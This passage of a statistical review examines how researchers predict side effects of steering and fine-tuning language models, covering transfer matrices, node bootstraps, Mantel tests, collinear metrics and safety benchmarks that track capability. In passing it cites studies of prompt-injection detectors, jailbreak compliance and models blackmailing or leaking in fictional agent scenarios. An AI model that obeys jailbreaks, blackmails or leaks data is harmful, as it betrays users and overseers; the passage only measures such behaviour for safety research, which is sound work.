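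The rank correlations and the top-five results cover only some of the targets. Ong and colleagues kept only behaviors that their probes could recognize reliably in unsteered text, which left 42, 37 and 46 of the 67 on the three models. They fixed this rule before any forecasting and without using steering results, so the selection is legitimate, but the results apply only to behaviors that pass. On all 67, the forecaster's rank correlations for new sources fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27. The 0.22, on Gemma-3-4B, is below the per-target mean's 0.26, but the forecaster stayed ahead on the other two models.

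Ong and colleagues also subtracted each target's average on the full set and rescored the forecaster. Its correlation fell only from 0.22 to 0.19 on Gemma-3-4B and from 0.27 to 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B. So the forecaster contains information about particular sources, even where it scores below the baseline overall.

Subtracting row and column averages (double centering) does not remove every simple pattern. About 64 percent of the variance in each matrix follows a single pattern, in which an effect is roughly how much the source makes answers more elaborate multiplied by how strongly the target responds to elaboration. If M_ij = uᵢvⱼ, double centering leaves (uᵢ − ū)(vⱼ − v̄), which is still a product of a source term and a target term. A predictor could therefore pass the test by measuring elaboration alone. A stricter test also removes the largest such product from the matrix. In Ong and colleagues'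 data, 80 to 85 percent of the significant effects kept their sign after this, so there is more to predict than elaboration.

### Effects that differ by direction

Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors where steering toward either one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. Ong and colleagues retested the ones they could, and nearly all held up. One of Hahm and colleagues' characters explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Fine-tuning on the duck style also brought out the hostility to friendships, but fine-tuning on the hostility never brought out the duck style.

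Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, has the same value in both directions, so when the effects in the two directions have opposite signs, it must be wrong about one of them. Ong and colleagues fitted a line to predict effect from similarity and tested it on behaviors left out of the fit. The held-out R squared for plain cosine was 0.06, 0.01 and 0.19 on the three models. The best of several variants reached 0.23, but the best variant differed between models, and a user could identify it only by measuring the matrix first.

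Symmetry alone cannot explain such low scores. The best symmetric predictor of a pair is the average of its two effects. If ρ is the correlation between M_ij and M_ji over all pairs, that average has an R squared of (1 + ρ)/2, so a symmetric predictor could reach 0.5 even if the two effects were uncorrelated. Most of cosine's failure must therefore have another cause, probably that the angle between two steering directions poorly predicts how either one changes the text.

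Symmetric predictors have had mixed results elsewhere. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that activation similarity had a correlation of only 0.31 with transfer across 56 pairs of simple tasks. Zhao and Zhong's predictor based on number preferences is also symmetric, yet it reached up to 0.72 after double centering. Their asymmetric predictor based on the teacher's activation shift did better in all 12 settings.

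Asymmetry also does not require anything specific to a pair. In the additive model,

M_ij − M_ji = (aᵢ − bᵢ) − (aⱼ − bⱼ) + (rᵢⱼ − rⱼᵢ),

so two behaviors will affect each other unequally if one is a strong source and the other a sensitive target. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, measured how much of the asymmetry arises this way. They studied 15 families of models that predict brain responses to pictures. For each family they generated images that draw the same predicted response as an original picture, then checked whether the other families' predictions also stayed the same. Source and target effects accounted for 90.7 percent of the squared asymmetry. On new pictures, these effects reduced the squared error by 30 percent compared with predicting the overall average, and adding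 the pair-specific remainder reduced it by a further 6.4 percent. In a matrix like this one, a symmetric similarity combined with source and target effects could do well despite the asymmetry.

### Choosing the baseline for the use

Target effects are real properties of a model, and for some decisions they are the most useful information. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on one benchmark in one language at a time and tested them on four benchmarks in 11 languages. When the training and test benchmark was the same but the language differed, the size of the gain depended mainly on the target language. Romance languages gained an average of 1.52 percentage points from training in other languages, while Hindi and Bengali gained 0.72. A developer who wants to know which languages will benefit least from such training can use these averages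 without a theory of particular language pairs.

A safety team with a new steering direction and time to check five behaviors should start with the ones that usually change most. A new predictor is worth using only if it identifies more of the large effects than a fixed list of those behaviors does. The team also shouldn't treat a low cosine between the new direction and the refusal direction as a reason to skip the refusal check, because Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal.

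When a developer is choosing between ten directions that all make answers more concise, the target effect on refusal is the same for all ten, so it cannot affect the choice. The developer needs a predictor that ranks sources correctly for a given target. If the developer cares about total disruption instead, the choice depends on source effects. Ong and colleagues predicted source effects from the length of each steering direction after passing it through their linear map. This length had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with the average size of each source's side effects. The correlations partly reflected the strength at which they had applied each direction, and controlling for this lowered them to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56.

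## Pairs that share a behavior and intervals that are too narrow

Twenty behaviors form 190 pairs (n(n − 1)/2 for n behaviors), and a transfer matrix has 380 off-diagonal entries because it records each direction separately. These entries are not independent, because each behavior belongs to 19 pairs, and its source and target effects make the entries in its row and column similar. Correlating a predictor with all 380 entries therefore makes the sample look larger than it is.

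### How much evidence a set of pairs contains

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, write the value for a pair of models i and j as

x_ij = μ + gᵢ + gⱼ + e_ij,

where gᵢ is what model i contributes to all its pairs and e_ij is specific to the pair. If these parts have variances σ_g² and σ_e², the variance of the average over all pairs of M models is

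Var(x̄) = 4σ_g²/M + σ_e²/[M(M − 1)/2].

Each model appears in M − 1 pairs, so gᵢ has weight 2/M in the average. Squaring that weight and summing over the M models gives the first term, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/M.

Suppose M = 20, σ_g² = 0.3 and σ_e² = 0.4. A single pair has a variance of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1, so treating the 190 pairs as independent gives a standard error of √(1/190), or 0.07. The formula gives a variance of 0.06 + 0.002 and a standard error of 0.25, which is about what 16 independent pairs would give.

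Correlations have a counterpart of the Moulton factor. If the predictor and the outcome are unrelated, sharing members multiplies the variance of their correlation by roughly

1 + 2(M − 2) · ρₓ · ρᵧ.

Here 2(M − 2) is the number of other pairs that share a member with a given pair, and ρₓ and ρᵧ are the correlations between two such pairs in the predictor and in the outcome. In Tieman and Markou's data on 38 models, differences between models account for 58.6 percent of the predictor's rank variance and 61 to 85 percent of the outcome's. The correlation between two pairs with one model in common is half that share, so ρₓ is about 0.29 and ρᵧ is between 0.31 and 0.43. The factor is then between 7 and 10, so the 703 pairs carry as much information as 70 to 100 independent pairs, and the ordinary standard error is about a third of what it should be.

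### Redrawing behaviors instead of pairs

A pair-level bootstrap draws entries of the matrix as if they were independent, so its intervals are too narrow for the same reason. A node bootstrap redraws the behaviors or models themselves. Tieman and Markou do this as follows:

1. Draw M models with replacement from the M in the study and put them in M slots.
2. Form every pair of two different slots and look up the measured values for the two models in them.
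3. Leave out self-pairs, where both slots hold the same model.
4. Recompute the whole statistic, including any adjustment for other variables.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

If model A comes up twice and model B three times, the pair A–B counts six times. On average, one in every M slot pairs matches a model with itself, which makes 18 or 19 of the 703. The researcher should drop these self-pairs. A model is as similar as possible to itself and shares all its own errors, so self-pairs would add points at the extreme of both scales and create a correlation. In a transfer matrix, where self-pairs form the diagonal, the researcher should also use the same draw of behaviors for rows and columns, since the same behavior can be a source and a target.

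To check the method, Tieman and Markou simulated 300 datasets in which the true association was zero and differences between models were as large as in the real data. The 95 percent interval wrongly excluded zero in nine datasets (3.0 percent), which is compatible with the intended 5 percent. A second method, which leaves out one model at a time, gave interval widths within about 12 percent of the first method's on every benchmark.

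The node bootstrap works poorly with very few behaviors, as does the ordinary cluster bootstrap. If a draw contains only two distinct behaviors, it has only one distinct pair, so the correlation can't be computed. The node bootstrap also overestimates standard errors when models hardly differ, as Owen's two-way bootstrap does, and its estimates can be about 70 percent too large.

A developer who cares only about the behaviors in the study should keep the whole matrix and redraw the test prompts or repeat the training runs.

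### Shared errors among 38 models

Someone who lets several language models vote, or has one check another, needs models that make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou tried to predict which models do. Their predictor uses repeated responses to 100 open-ended prompts. It measures how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, after removing what response length and the frequency of each character code would explain. The outcome is how often the two models give the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, corrected for chance.

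Pairs of models whose responses differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers. The correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers was negative on all ten benchmarks and averaged −0.216, with a 95 percent interval of −0.309 to −0.122. These correlations control for the two models' average accuracy, the gap between their accuracies, and how much their responses differ in meaning.

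Tieman and Markou calculated that interval from the spread of the ten benchmark results, not from the node bootstrap, so it describes how the association might vary on other benchmarks for the same 38 models. All ten results use the same predictor values, so an unusual set of models could push all of them in one direction. When the researchers resampled the models, the interval excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. The table shows two of them, with the interval that the standard formula would give for 703 independent pairs.

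| Benchmark | Correlation | If pairs were independent | Node bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −0.04 | −0.12 to 0.03 | −0.31 to 0.18 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.24 | −0.31 to −0.17 | −0.47 to −0.02 |

The node intervals are more than three times as wide, about as expected from the factor of 7 to 10. If all ten correlations rose or fell together when the set of models changed, the interval for their average would be roughly as wide as the one for MMLU-Pro and would just reach zero. The interval would be much narrower if the correlations changed separately. Drawing one set of models per resample and averaging the correlations for all ten benchmarks over that set would show which case is closer to the truth.

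The size of the association also depends on the adjustments. It shrinks to −0.128 or −0.106 when a stronger model measures differences in meaning, but grows to −0.257 when Tieman and Markou subtract each model's own effect from both the predictor and the outcome. The subtraction removes the main source of dependence between pairs, and the node intervals become about a quarter narrower. Both now exclude zero, at −0.45 to −0.09 on TruthfulQA and −0.50 to −0.17 on MMLU-Pro. This adjusted estimate is the better evidence that the association would hold for other models, although it was positive on one benchmark.

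Larger groups inflate the apparent sample size even more. The 38 models form 501,942 possible groups of five. Tieman and Markou selected the 200 most diverse groups, in which each model appears 26 times on average. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. They sensibly based the interval for this difference, 0.35 to 2.17, on the ten benchmarks rather than the 200 groups. As before, the interval treats the models as fixed.

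### Robust standard errors and permutation tests

A dyadic-robust standard error handles shared members without resampling (a dyad is a pair). Tieman and Markou cite a 2015 paper on the subject by Aronow, Samii and Assenova. For an average over N pairs, the squared standard error is

(1/N²) · Σ(x_p − x̄)(x_q − x̄),

where the sum runs over every combination of pairs p and q that have a member in common, including each pair with itself. It extends Miller's clustered standard error, with "has a member in common" in place of "belongs to the same group", and there is a version for regression slopes. It is quick to compute but unreliable with few behaviors. Under the additive model above, the uncorrected formula gives on average only (M − 2)(M − 3)/[M(M − 1)] of the true variance. This is 81 percent with 20 behaviors and 17 percent with four.

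The Mantel test checks whether two matrices are related. The researcher shuffles the behavior labels in one matrix, which reorders its rows and columns in the same way, and recomputes the correlation with the other matrix. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. Because whole rows and columns move together, each matrix keeps its own source and target effects. Social network researchers use the same shuffle for correlations and regressions and call it the quadratic assignment procedure. Both methods test only whether a relation exists, so an interval for its strength requires another method.

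Shuffling the labels assumes that the behaviors are interchangeable. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) violated this assumption by simulating two unrelated quantities at 50 places on a map, each varying smoothly, so that neighboring places had similar values. Nearby places then tend to be similar in both quantities, so the two matrices of differences resemble each other. Shuffling destroys the smoothness in one of them, so the shuffled correlations vary too little. With the strongest smoothness they tried, tests meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate had a rate of 25 to 40 percent, and as much as 55 percent with 200 places.

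Ecologists often try to solve this with a partial Mantel test, which first removes each matrix's linear relation with geographic distance. Guillot and Rousset found that it failed almost as badly, because most of the smooth pattern remains after the adjustment and the shuffle then destroys it. In a simulation based on 196 real sampling sites in Cameroon, the false positive rate was 27.5 percent. The tests worked when at least one of the two quantities had no smooth pattern.

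Models from the same family could be related in the way neighboring places are. Models from one company may share both a writing style and certain errors, even if style and errors are otherwise unrelated. Adding a third matrix that marks which models come from the same company would not fully correct for this, because some companies' models also resemble each other. The node bootstrap has the same weakness if it resamples models from the same family independently.

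### Training on 49 values

Liu and colleagues have a much larger table. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, and trained models on 49 of them, one at a time. They then tested every trained model on all 66 values, in scenarios where two values recommend different actions. Excluding the cells where the trained and tested values are the same leaves 49 × 66 − 49 = 3,185 cells. They did this for four base models and two training methods, one based on example answers and one on preferences between answers.

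The best predictors compare a model's activations when its answers support a value with its activations when its answers oppose that value. The similarity of two values on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.45 with transfer, compared with 0.05 for the written descriptions.

The uncertainty of these figures depends on what the bootstrap resamples, which the paper does not make clear. The caption of the main table describes the 95 percent intervals only as "computed by bootstrapping". A later table, on ways of sorting values into categories, refers to "bootstrapped steerability metrics", which could mean the cells of the matrix or the scenario scores behind them. Resampling cells would treat 3,185 dependent numbers as independent. Resampling scenarios would measure the noise in the scores for these particular values. A claim about values in general would require resampling the values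 themselves.

The main comparison, between correlations of 0.45 and 0.05, probably holds even if the intervals are too narrow. If the cells were independent, the interval around 0.45 would be about 0.42 to 0.48. Intervals five times as wide would run from 0.30 to 0.58 around 0.45 and from −0.12 to 0.22 around 0.05, so they still would not overlap. A gap of a few hundredths between two activation-based predictors would be much less certain. The best way to test such a gap is to compute both correlations in each resample and take the difference, as Tieman and Markou do when they compare their predictor with differences in meaning.

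The eight combinations of base model and training method are not eight independent confirmations, because they use the same values and their matrices are correlated (0.87 to 0.94 between base models trained by the same method, and 0.58 to 0.69 across methods). Their agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on the base model, but it does not increase the number of values.

An earlier account of the project, *may research note*, shows how much the larger set of values helped. It covers nine rules, such as not telling white lies, and reports a correlation of about 0.32 over 72 off-diagonal cells, a number of data points it calls "pretty limited". If those cells were independent, the p-value would be about 0.006. But the similarity of two rules is the same in both directions, so the predictor takes only 36 different values. If sharing a rule mattered as much as sharing a model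 does in Tieman and Markou's data, those 36 pairs would carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.32 over 15 pairs is far from significant.

### Models trained on overlapping sets of values

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on six values each. They used coherence, the average similarity of activations among the six values, to predict how often a model returned to its values after they inserted an answer violating those values into the conversation. The rank correlation was 0.43 (p = 0.0005). Coherence based on written descriptions had a correlation of 0.12.

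The 64 models are not independent either. Each value appears in about eight of them, and two random sets of six from 49 share at least one value 56 percent of the time. But the dependence is weaker than in a matrix of pairs, because a single value is only a sixth of a set. Even if coherence and robustness were both sums of contributions from single values, the variance of the correlation would only slightly more than double, and the p-value would rise to about 0.02.

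The choice of sets matters more. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets, divided nearly the full range of coherence into four equal bands, and took 16 sets from each band. Including so many extreme sets is an efficient way to test whether coherence matters, but it also raises the correlation, just as looking only at similar sets lowers it. If coherence is roughly normally distributed among random sets, it varies about 1.5 times as much among the selected ones. A correlation of 0.43 among the selected sets then corresponds to about 0.30 among random sets, by the formula for subsets.

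The selection also favors the activation-based predictor over descriptions. The bands spread out coherence measured from activations but did not control the spread of coherence measured from descriptions. With 64 models, the interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, which includes 0.30. The experiment supports a link between activation-based coherence and robustness, but it is weaker evidence that descriptions would predict robustness less well.

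### Fifty shuffles of 18 datasets

Repeatedly reshuffling a small collection of datasets can similarly inflate a sample. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) wanted to predict which dataset would most improve a detector of prompt injections, texts that trick a model into following an attacker's instructions. They randomly shuffled 18 datasets 50 times, each time using ten as the basic training data, one as the test set and six as candidates for addition. The predictor was the similarity between a candidate and the test set in a model's activations, and the outcome was the gain in accuracy from adding that candidate.

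Six candidates in each of 50 shuffles make 300 comparisons, and LeVi and colleagues report their correlations with N = 300. Similarity of the ordinary activations correlated with the gain at only 0.03. Several versions that first add a question to each prompt, such as whether it is malicious, reached 0.37. If the 300 comparisons were independent, any correlation beyond 0.11 would be significant. But they aren't independent, because each dataset is the test set about three times and a candidate about 17 times. The six comparisons in a shuffle also share a test set and the basic training data, so an error in the starting accuracy affects all six gains. More shuffles would average out the luck of the division, but they would reuse the same 18 datasets. With 5,000 shuffles, N would be 30,000 and even a correlation of 0.02 would count as significant.

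In the paper's most striking result, a combination of three predictors picked the best candidate 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. That is 18 of 19 shuffles, as the combination could not be calculated for the other 31. The eight types of activation and eight measures of similarity allow 41,664 combinations of three. LeVi and colleagues chose the best ones on the same shuffles they used to score them, and they acknowledge that the figure may be optimistic. To test its stability, they recalculated the predictor on 15 of the shuffles, using 20 random samples of prompts at each sample size, and the success rate stayed between 78 and 87 percent. The choice of prompts therefore matters little, but the 300 evaluations at each sample size all reuse the same 15 shuffles.

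The best pair of predictors that worked in all 50 shuffles was right 62 percent of the time. That is far above chance even for a sample of 18, so similarity after an added question probably carries some information about which dataset will help. But the pair was the best of up to 2,016, so its accuracy on a new collection of datasets could be lower by an unknown amount.

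## Metrics that measure nearly the same thing

Researchers usually test several predictors. From the same activations, they can compute similarity at every layer, with several distance measures, using either the last token or an average over all tokens. The resulting metrics are often collinear, meaning they correlate strongly with each other. Collinearity usually does little harm to a forecast, but it can badly mislead researchers about how strong the evidence is and which metric accounts for the predictive power.

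### Agreement between near-copies

Suppose two metrics have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and the first has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. The second metric's correlation with the outcome must then lie within

0.95 × 0.5 ± √[(1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.5²)],

which is between 0.20 and 0.75. It was bound to be positive, so it barely counts as confirmation. By the same reasoning as for grouped observations, k metrics that correlate with each other at ρ are worth about k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Ten metrics with ρ = 0.9 are worth 1.1.

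Ogunade tested and later abandoned the hypothesis that a predictor's between-language share determines how much pooling inflates its correlation. The 27 data points were three statistics at three layers in each of three models, so they overlapped heavily. The correlation across them was +0.415, with a p-value of 0.032 in a permutation test that shuffled the features as if they were independent. A bootstrap interval ran from −0.031 to +0.737, which includes zero.

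Ogunade attributes the disagreement to the overlap, but the two results are close, since one only just passes the usual threshold and the other only just misses it. The correlations for the individual models are more informative: +0.917 for one and +0.133 for each of the other two. Ogunade formed the hypothesis on two of the models and added the third to test it, so only the third model's correlation, +0.133, is new evidence. With nine overlapping features, that result doesn't confirm a relation, though it can't rule out a moderate one.

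An outcome can also measure nearly the same thing as its predictor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks in several steps, with a test of whether it answers forbidden requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The correlation across 19 models, adjusted for general knowledge, was 0.72, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 from resampling whole developers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the paper treats the result as evidence that the tests agree, not that AgentHarm predicts safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only 0.13, although the difference between the two correlations is uncertain with so few developers.

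### Weights that change sign

A researcher who wants to know which of two metrics matters may enter both in a regression. The variance inflation factor measures how much their overlap increases the variance of a metric's weight. Gregorich, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021), in *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors*, give it as

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of that metric's variance that the other metrics explain. For two metrics with a correlation of 0.95, the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.9025), or about 10, so the standard errors are about three times as large as they would be without the overlap.

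The signs can also flip. If r₁ and r₂ are the metrics' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, the weight of the first metric, in standard deviations, is

b₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂ · r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

Suppose two metrics correlate with the outcome at r₁ = 0.50 and r₂ = 0.45, and with each other at r₁₂ = 0.95. Their standardized regression weights are then 0.74 and −0.26, so the second metric appears to lower the outcome even though its correlation with the outcome is positive. If r₁ and r₂ were swapped, the weights would swap too. With 60 independent behaviors, the difference of 0.05 between r₁ and r₂ is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily have reversed it. Adding the second metric raises R squared only from 0.250 to 0.256.

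Two correlated predictors can greatly change each other's weights even when their variance inflation factors are below 10, a common threshold for concern. Gregorich and colleagues give an example with two measurements from chest scans of COVID-19 patients, which had a correlation of 0.76 and variance inflation factors far below 10. Adding one measurement to the model reduced the other's weight by 102 percent, taking it slightly past zero.

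Dropping one of the metrics makes the remaining weight stable, but that weight now includes whatever the dropped metric contributed. Letting an algorithm choose which metric to drop is no better. Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*, simulated data on complications after radiotherapy and compared eight regression methods. Stronger collinearity made the choice of predictors less stable, especially with the lasso, a regression that sets some weights to exactly zero. They advise against selecting predictors from the data in such cases, because readers may conclude that the selected predictors are more strongly related to the outcome than the excluded ones. If the lasso keeps layer 14 and drops layer 15, we therefore learn little about either layer.

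Sometimes a different pair of variables solves the problem. Gregorich and colleagues describe a count of all white blood cells and a count of one type of white blood cell, with a variance inflation factor of 28. Replacing the total with the count of all other white blood cells lowers the factor to 1.8 and loses no information. For two similarity metrics on the same scale, the researcher can use their average and their difference, which are uncorrelated if the metrics have equal variance. In the example above, the correlation with the outcome is 0.48 for the average and 0.16 for the difference. With 60 behaviors, a correlation of 0.16 is not significantly different from zero, so the data support using the average but can't show which metric is better.

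### Choosing the winner afterwards

If a researcher tests 20 independent, useless metrics at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The strongest of the 20 correlations can also look impressive, with a typical absolute value of about 0.27 for 60 behaviors and about 0.6 for 12.

Near-copies reduce the number of real chances to win. If every pair of the 20 metrics has a correlation of 0.9, the chance of a false positive falls from 64 to about 15 percent. The usual correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, would then be too strict. A permutation test of the maximum adapts to the overlap:

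1. Compute the correlation of every candidate metric with the outcome and record the largest, ignoring signs.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the behaviors, keeping all the runs for one behavior together, and leave the table of metrics as it is.
3. Recompute all the correlations and record the largest again.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

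Each shuffle preserves the correlations between the metrics because the metrics stay together. The candidates must include everything the researcher tried, so a study that reports the best layer, as Li and colleagues do, should include all the layers. The test gives a valid p-value, but the best candidate's correlation is still too high on average, and only fresh data can correct that.

Researchers can score a single set of answers with several metrics. In Wang and colleagues' study, models judged whether stored records of an agent's actions were safe. Their judgments can be scored by specificity (the share of safe records that the model calls safe), recall (the share of unsafe records that it calls unsafe) or balanced accuracy (the average of the two). Across 18 models, the adjusted correlations of these three scores with avoiding blackmail and leaks were +0.41, −0.46 and +0.19. A researcher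 who chose the metric after seeing these results could use specificity to report that good judges behave better, or recall to report that they behave worse.

Small samples make such choices riskier. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between specificity and AgentHarm safety across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

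### Safety scores that follow capability

Two metrics can also agree because a third variable affects both. General capability is an obvious candidate, since more capable models tend to do better on most tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety benchmarks mainly reflect general capability. The paper combines twelve capability benchmarks into one score, which captures 71 percent of the variance among 26 chat models. It then computes the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, where higher scores always mean safer behavior. It also correlates the safety benchmarks with training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, for the 21 models where compute could be estimated.

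| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by a language model | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
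| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −0.67 | −0.67 |

A developer knows the training compute before running any safety test, so a new predictor of TruthfulQA scores would have to do better than compute, which already reaches 0.83. "Safetywashing" in the title means presenting capability gains as safety progress.

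A correlation of 0.8 between a benchmark and capability leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, and some of that may reflect a separate safety property. Ren and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they interpret a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability. The low correlations are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, the interval around 0.33 would run from about −0.06 to 0.64, and it would be wider if the models were related.

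Two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, differed greatly in their correlation with accuracy. Across language models, the correlation was only 0.20 for calibration error but 0.96 for the Brier score. The Brier score combines calibration with how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. It can work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but across models it mostly tracks accuracy.

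Later studies support the general finding, with some qualifications. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and resampled whole model families to compute intervals. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result developers publish, was closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks.

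Tests of what models do seem to depend less on capability than tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between models' tendency toward unsafe actions and their ratings on LMArena, a public ranking of general ability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety. Wang and colleagues found that knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary agent tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded that comparison from 21 to 40 models, although the change was within the margin of error. So researchers can't assume even the direction of capability's influence, and need to measure it for each outcome and set of models.

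### Answer length and scoring method

Answer length can affect both a predictor and the behavior it is meant to predict. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones in nearly all the reasoning models it examines. Length is therefore a legitimate predictor of errors that takes very little compute to measure, and any more elaborate predictor should have to predict errors better than length does.

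But length can also make a predictor look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) tested eight ways of predicting from a model's uncertainty whether its answer is correct. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so longer answers look less certain. Some automatic measures of correctness also penalize long answers, because they count the words an answer shares with a short reference text. Length alone did about as well as serious methods under those measures, but came last when another language model judged correctness.

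Santilli and colleagues prove that random errors in the outcome add noise to the comparison between predictors without favoring any of them, whereas errors that correlate with a predictor's scores bias the comparison. They recommend language models as judges, which agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. Using such a judge removes most of the length bias but can introduce another shared error if the same model also helps produce the predictor.

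Desai and colleagues examined benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that two benchmarks were more alike if a language model graded both than if both were meant to measure the same thing. They used a partial Mantel test, which Guillot and Rousset found unreliable in other data, so the p-values may not be reliable here either. Still, if the same model grades both a predictor and an outcome, the two may correlate because of how that model grades.

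*The First Token Knows* (2026) checks whether a confidence score based on an answer's first token is related to the answer's length, and reports correlations of −0.11 to −0.25. Adjusting for whether the answer was correct removed most of the correlation on one dataset, but left about −0.18 for two models on another. Length explains at most 6.5 percent of the variance in the score, so if the score predicts correctness well, length cannot be the main reason. A more direct test would check whether the score still predicts correctness among answers of similar length.

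### Why a noisy control is not enough

The standard response to a shared driver is a partial correlation, which removes the part of the predictor and the outcome that the driver explains and correlates what remains. This works only if the researcher measures the driver accurately. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that reflects the real quantity and not noise. Suppose the predictor and the outcome each have a correlation of ρ with capability and are otherwise unrelated, and the measure of capability has a reliability of α. The partial correlation should be zero, but it is

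ρ²(1 − α) / (1 − αρ²).

| Reliability of the capability measure | Partial correlation when ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0 (no control) | 0.64 |

Controlling for a capability measure with a respectable reliability of 0.7 still leaves a partial correlation of 0.35, more than half of the original 0.64. With 100 independent models, that partial correlation would have a p-value of about 0.0004, and the researcher would conclude that the predictor detects something beyond capability.

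Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. The correlation over 120 days was 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, lowered it only to 0.33, while controlling for the recorded temperature lowered it to −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a significant but false relation 92 percent of the time. Larger samples make this false positive more likely because they make the leftover correlation easier to detect.

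Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that take reliability into account. A simpler check is to calculate how unreliable the control would have to be to explain the whole result. If the predictor and the outcome correlate at r(xy), and at r(xm) and r(ym) with the measured driver, the answer is

α = r(xm) · r(ym) / r(xy).

In the example with ρ = 0.8, this gives 0.7, the true reliability, so the result could be entirely due to capability. An answer of 0.2 would be reassuring, because a careful average of several benchmarks is surely more reliable than that. By this standard, noise in the measure of knowledge cannot explain Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, since knowledge correlated with the jailbreak test at only 0.08. But a control can also miss part of the driver entirely. Wang and colleagues note that their two knowledge tests do not measure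 the ability to plan or use tools.

### Measuring what a metric adds

For many purposes, a researcher can test how much a metric improves forecasts without settling what it measures. The researcher fits one rule using a simple baseline, such as training compute, answer length or the model's own confidence, and another using both the baseline and the new metric, then compares their errors on behaviors or models that were not used to fit either rule. The test is valid even when the baseline is noisy. A new metric that is only a second noisy measure of capability may still improve the forecast. That improvement is real, but the researcher can't claim that it comes from something other than capability.

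Such a gain was small in Ogunade's data. With one language held out at a time, adding internal statistics to the cheap model's confidence when choosing inputs for the expensive model raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, depending on the budget. The standard deviation across the 11 languages was about 1.8 points, so even the largest gain could easily be chance. Yet one of these statistics was related to the original outcome with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ after correction for 27 tests.

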